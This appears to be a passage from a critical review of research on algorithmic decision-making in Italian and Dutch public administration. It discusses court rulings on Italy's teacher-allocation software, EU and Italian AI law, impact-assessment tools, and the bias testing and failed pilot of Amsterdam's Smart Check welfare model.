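There was at least one important legal precedent. In 2016 the teachers' union Gilda asked the ministry for the algorithm behind that year's transfers. The ministry provided a descriptive memorandum but not the source code, arguing that code wasn't an administrative document and that intellectual property law protected it. TAR Lazio (2017) rejected both arguments. A contractor, HPE Services, had written the software, but the judges treated it as part of the administrative act because it alone determined where each teacher went. The court's technical report on the software suggests that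 an outside expert had examined the code before 2022.

The 2022 release may still have been the ministry's first without a lawsuit. But after losing in 2017 and 2019, the ministry had few legal arguments left for refusing, which explains its openness at least as well as institutional memory does. It was also not open with everyone. According to AlgorithmWatch, when the union Gilda asked for the software that assigns short-term teachers, the ministry withheld the part needed for a technical analysis, and the union went back to court. Huyskes's account does not make clear whether Privacy Network received the code of this program or of an earlier one.

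### The case for institutional black-boxing

Huyskes argues that the software was too simple for its mathematics to have made it opaque. It was a set of coded rules, yet it sent thousands of teachers to the wrong place and nobody could explain why. The opacity must therefore come from the people who commissioned the system, failed to document it and didn't answer questions about it. One informant told Huyskes that technological processes in the administration are "90% undocumented". On this argument, researchers who treat the algorithm as the black box give officials an excuse.

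The software for the 2016 transfers was complex in some ways, but this does little to weaken Huyskes's argument. The program had to handle several phases and categories of teacher, and if the technical report is right, even a programmer would have struggled to read it. But this kind of complexity comes from poor workmanship and poor records, and a competent client could have refused to accept the product.

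Huyskes's use of the failed interviews is weaker. She treats the officials' reluctance to take part as a crucial finding, a human counterpart to the opacity of the software. But officials might also have stayed silent because they were busy, needed a superior's permission, had been told not to discuss pending lawsuits, or distrusted someone from a campaigning organisation. Forty percent of the people she identified did agree to talk, and without a comparable figure for Dutch officials it is hard to call this low. Her theory also risks being unfalsifiable, because it counts both descriptions of secrecy and failures to reply as confirmation. A fairer test would be to send the same offices similar questions about a procedure that involves no software. If they were just as silent, the secrecy would have little to do with algorithms, which would support Huyskes's view that it comes from the institution.

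Huyskes's role in founding the Observatory is less of a problem for the FOI replies than for the interviews, because the wording of a written reply doesn't depend on who reads it. Her selection of replies could still be biased, since a campaigner may remember the absurd ones better than the helpful ones, and the article doesn't report how many offices answered fully, partly or not at all. The court rulings are the best support for her argument because neither Huyskes nor Privacy Network produced them and the judges had the ministry's defence to consider.

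The rulings establish that teachers were treated arbitrarily and without explanation. Galetta calls the case a "peculiar" form of algorithmic discrimination, caused by inaccurate data and multiplied by automation. But inaccurate data can harm anyone, and discrimination in the usual legal sense requires a disadvantage linked to a characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin or religion. The clearest finding of unequal treatment in the Consiglio di Stato's December ruling concerned special-needs teachers, whom a five-year rule had kept from transferring to ordinary posts. People had written that rule, and it distinguished teachers by the type of post they held. Most Italian teachers are women, and a distant posting may be especially hard on those who care for relatives, but showing sex discrimination would require comparing how men and women fared in the same procedure. The Italian case therefore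 supports Huyskes's research on accountability much better than her research on discrimination.

### Officials in Italy and the Netherlands

In the thesis, Huyskes concludes that officials in both countries increasingly defer responsibility to automated systems. In Italy, the ministry did this by arguing in court that the algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own directives, and so had to be lawful if they were. The judges replied that the ministry had assumed the algorithm matched the directives and needed to prove it. The teachers complained that they couldn't find any official who had looked at their case.

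Dutch officials had a larger part in the decisions. The risk model in the childcare benefits scandal selected applications, but officials then reviewed them, demanded documents and labelled parents as fraudsters. They could defer to a high score without knowing the reason for it. No official reviewed the Italian placements, so requiring human review in Italy would have added a step that the Dutch procedure already had and that didn't protect the Dutch parents.

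The word "increasingly" is harder to support, because Huyskes would need to compare how officials explained their decisions before and after automation. An official in the 1980s could just as easily have pointed to a regulation or a superior. In the two cases, officials relied on systems they couldn't explain, but that doesn't show that officials took more responsibility before automation.

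## The remedies Huyskes proposes and how they fare

If discrimination starts in institutions, better software alone can't fix it. Huyskes concludes in *The Machinery of Government* that transparency requires a "cultural and institutional shift" as well as technical fixes. In their papers, she and her co-authors say authorities should disclose and understand the systems they use, assess possible harm before using them, and let the people affected ask whether a system is needed. Immanence, which Huyskes co-founded, offers such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in some of this advice.

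### Transparency and in-house skill

To be transparent in Huyskes's sense, an authority would have to publish a list of its systems, with their code and impact assessments. It would also need staff who can understand the software it buys, because an office that doesn't know it has an algorithm can't disclose it. Italy's national AI strategy promises training, but Huyskes found no plan for it beyond one-off courses. Her informant at the data protection authority suggested sharing data protection impact assessments, but also pointed out that privacy law doesn't require one for every project.

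People cannot challenge a system they have never heard of, so disclosure is useful. There is less evidence that it makes systems fairer. The Italian education ministry released its teacher-allocation code in 2022, but Huyskes reports no improvement in the placements as a result. According to a motion put to the Tweede Kamer in the 2024–25 parliamentary year, Dutch authorities still used opaque risk indicators to select people for fraud checks. The motion called on the government to inform people whenever software had helped to select them. Such a notice would be more useful than a public list to someone under investigation, because they would learn that there was something to contest.

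The EU's AI Act leaves out much of the software that Huyskes studies. She writes that simple coded rules fall outside its definition of AI, and the Act's text largely supports this. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions. Some rule-based programs do count as AI, such as an expert system that reasons from encoded medical knowledge to a diagnosis. The teacher-allocation program, a series of if-then rules, would probably not count. Privacy law and the principles of the Consiglio di Stato would still apply to it, whether or not it counts as AI.

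Italy's own AI law, Law 132 of 2025, requires public offices to make sure that the people concerned can find out how an AI system works and that its use is traceable. AI may only support a decision, and a human official remains solely responsible for it. Offices must also train their staff using the money and people they already have, which won't help much in an office with no computer scientists. The law takes its definition of AI from the EU Act, so it doesn't cover most simple coded rules either.

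### Impact assessment before use

Utrecht University's Data School, where Huyskes is an affiliated researcher, has made two assessment tools that are popular with Dutch authorities. The Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA) guides civil servants through a discussion of the ethical choices in a data project. In the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), they answer questions about why they want an algorithm, what data and methods it uses, how they will use the results and which fundamental rights it could affect.

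Van Schie and colleagues accept that these tools make the relevant laws and values explicit, but object that they include little about the existing power relations of race, class and gender in a policy field. Civil servants find these relations hard to recognise because they are part of normal work. An official who has always regarded single mothers as likely cheats could answer every question honestly without mentioning this belief.

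The authors' alternative is category analysis, which they applied to Rotterdam's list of variables. An authority could carry it out before using a system, in four steps:

1. Obtain the full list of variables, including any that the developers calculated from others.
2. Ask of each variable whether it describes a person's conduct, their legal entitlement, or only who they are and how they live.
3. Study the history of the policy field to find out which groups officials have treated with suspicion.
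4. Combine the variables into a profile of the person the system seems to be looking for, and compare it with that history.

The chapter doesn't explain what an authority should do if the profile matches the history. Deleting variables may not be enough, because the remaining ones can act as proxies. The analysis also needs someone who knows the history. Officials who overlook power relations when they fill in a FRAIA would probably overlook them in a list of variables too.

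Van Schie and colleagues did their own analysis after journalists had published which kinds of people scored highest in Rotterdam, so they already knew what to look for. To test the method properly, analysts would have to write down which groups they expect a system to disadvantage before anyone runs the model.

Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that evaluate people's eligibility for welfare benefits. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The article doesn't require them to study the history of the policy field or consult the people affected, although the preamble suggests consulting them.

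This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has moved the obligations for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 27. Orrick also notes that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could make it easier for authorities to test their systems.

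### Models from other places

An authority may also adopt a model that someone else built for another place or task. Huyskes and colleagues distinguish four scenarios by whether the setting, the purpose or both have changed. They offer the scenarios as a way to examine a project, and each suggests questions to ask before adopting a model.

| Scenario | What changes | Example in the paper | Questions to ask |
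|---|---|---|---|
| Native deployment | Neither | COMPAS, a program that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend | Whose past decisions produced the training data, and were they fair? |
| Model translation | Setting | Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease, licensed for use in India and Thailand | Does it work for people here, and do they want what it aims to achieve? |
| Function creep | Purpose | The Dutch childcare benefits model | What was it built to predict, and is that what we need to know? |
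| Double drift | Both | iSentry, video software for the Australian military, later used to watch civilians in South Africa | Is there any evidence that it works for this task in this place? |

The questions matter because a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from, so nobody can fully specify it in advance. Correlations that held in one place may not hold in another. The South African system flags "unusual" behaviour such as running or lingering, which may mean something different on a city street than at a military site. This system is also a better example of a change of purpose than the Dutch childcare benefits model, because official accounts contradict the claim that the Dutch model came from a bank.

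Huyskes and colleagues argue that developers can retrain a model on local data, translate its interface and comply with local law without examining its goal. Google aims for six million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, with local partners and ministries involved. The authors find it unclear whether anyone has gone beyond technical integration to question the assumptions in the design. They don't report any harm from the plan, so it illustrates only a possible risk.

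Using a model for its intended purpose, in the country its data came from, isn't necessarily safe either. US courts used COMPAS as its developer intended, and it was trained on US criminal records, yet an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias. Huyskes and colleagues warn that harm can be harder to notice in such cases, because the model's assumptions match those of the people using it. Since they find risks in all four scenarios, an authority can't decide whether to use a model just by identifying which scenario applies.

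### The right to say no

Participatory design gives the people affected by a system a say in whether and how it is built. This demand comes naturally to constructivists, who see any technology as only one of several possible outcomes, including having no system at all. Huyskes and colleagues want local actors to be free to ask whether they need a model, change its purpose and set their own standards for judging it. They add that this becomes harder when outside companies control the cloud services or training platforms.

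The authors make this argument in a short passage of a paper that is mainly about communities that receive technology from abroad. They don't specify who would speak for the people affected, at what stage an authority would have to consult them, or whether it could overrule them. These details would determine how much power people gained by participating.

Benefit recipients may well use such a right to refuse. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of their views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of it. The study also calls for participatory development.

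### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried bias testing, impact assessment and consultation on one system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

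The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which makes it easier to see how the model reaches a score. The model used 15 variables, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The city also did a data protection impact assessment and an IAMA, the Dutch name for a FRAIA, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. This was native deployment in Huyskes and colleagues' terms, since Amsterdam built the model for its own use.

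In late 2021 the developers presented their plans to the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and consisted of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, its members objected to treating a person's year of birth as a risk factor. The developers dropped age and reduced the number of variables, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

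The city went ahead anyway. Recipients had influenced the design but could not stop the project, which falls short of what Huyskes and colleagues ask for. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Its published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

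The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of applicants in every group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with three others for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
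| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants were mistaken. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in the data to be worth investigating, against 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, a model that makes mistakes can't treat them equally on every measure.

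In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The developers then retrained the model. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to past cases that had been worth investigating and more weight to those that had not, and they did the opposite for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city hadn't checked.

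This correction shows a serious limit of category analysis. The developers changed the weights of the training cases, not the variables, so an analysis of the variables would have given the same result for both versions, even though one was much harder on migrants.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the responsible alderman ended the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

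Part of the problem was the training data. Investigators had judged more than half of the past cases to be worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the benefit population. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city therefore set the threshold for a flag too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Investigating a random sample of applications would have given the developers more representative data.

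The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse's account is more convincing because Lighthouse published the figures behind its analysis. Lighthouse also points out that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly.

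It may be fairer to call the pilot's results on bias inconclusive. In an invented example, the model wrongly flags 110 of 800 women and 90 of 800 men. Women are then wrongly flagged 22 percent more often, but even if the model were unbiased, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in eight. The pilot was probably too small to prove that the model discriminated against women, and it certainly did not prove to the city that the model was free of such discrimination.

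Amsterdam's openness worked better than its model. The city gave Lighthouse the code and documents at once, then ran the journalists' tests on its own data and returned only totals, which protected applicants' privacy. Outsiders discovered the effect on parents this way. The public register was less useful. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating almost all groups more equally than the existing process.

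### Caseworkers or a tested model?

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. A city can test a model on thousands of old applications and adjust it before it affects anyone, which is hardly possible with caseworkers. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias while developing the model, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

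Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that testing could solve the problem. He said that correcting the bias against migrants in general might leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such effects would be hard to detect. He suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and its distrust of recipients.

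The caseworkers' results also pose a problem for Huyskes. If models pick up an institution's old prejudices, one would expect the caseworkers to have wrongly flagged migrants more often, but they did so less often. The measure could miss some prejudice, though. A flag counted as wrong only if an investigator decided the application hadn't needed investigation, and the city admitted that this judgement was subjective. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants, some wrongful flags against them would have counted as correct.

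It is therefore still unclear whether a tested model would be better than caseworkers. Finding out would require a trial in which both screen the same applications and investigators check a random sample of all of them, without knowing which applicants each had flagged. The trial could show which method makes fewer mistakes and spreads them more evenly. It wouldn't resolve the Participation Council's objection that scoring every applicant to catch a small minority is disproportionate, which would apply even to an accurate model.
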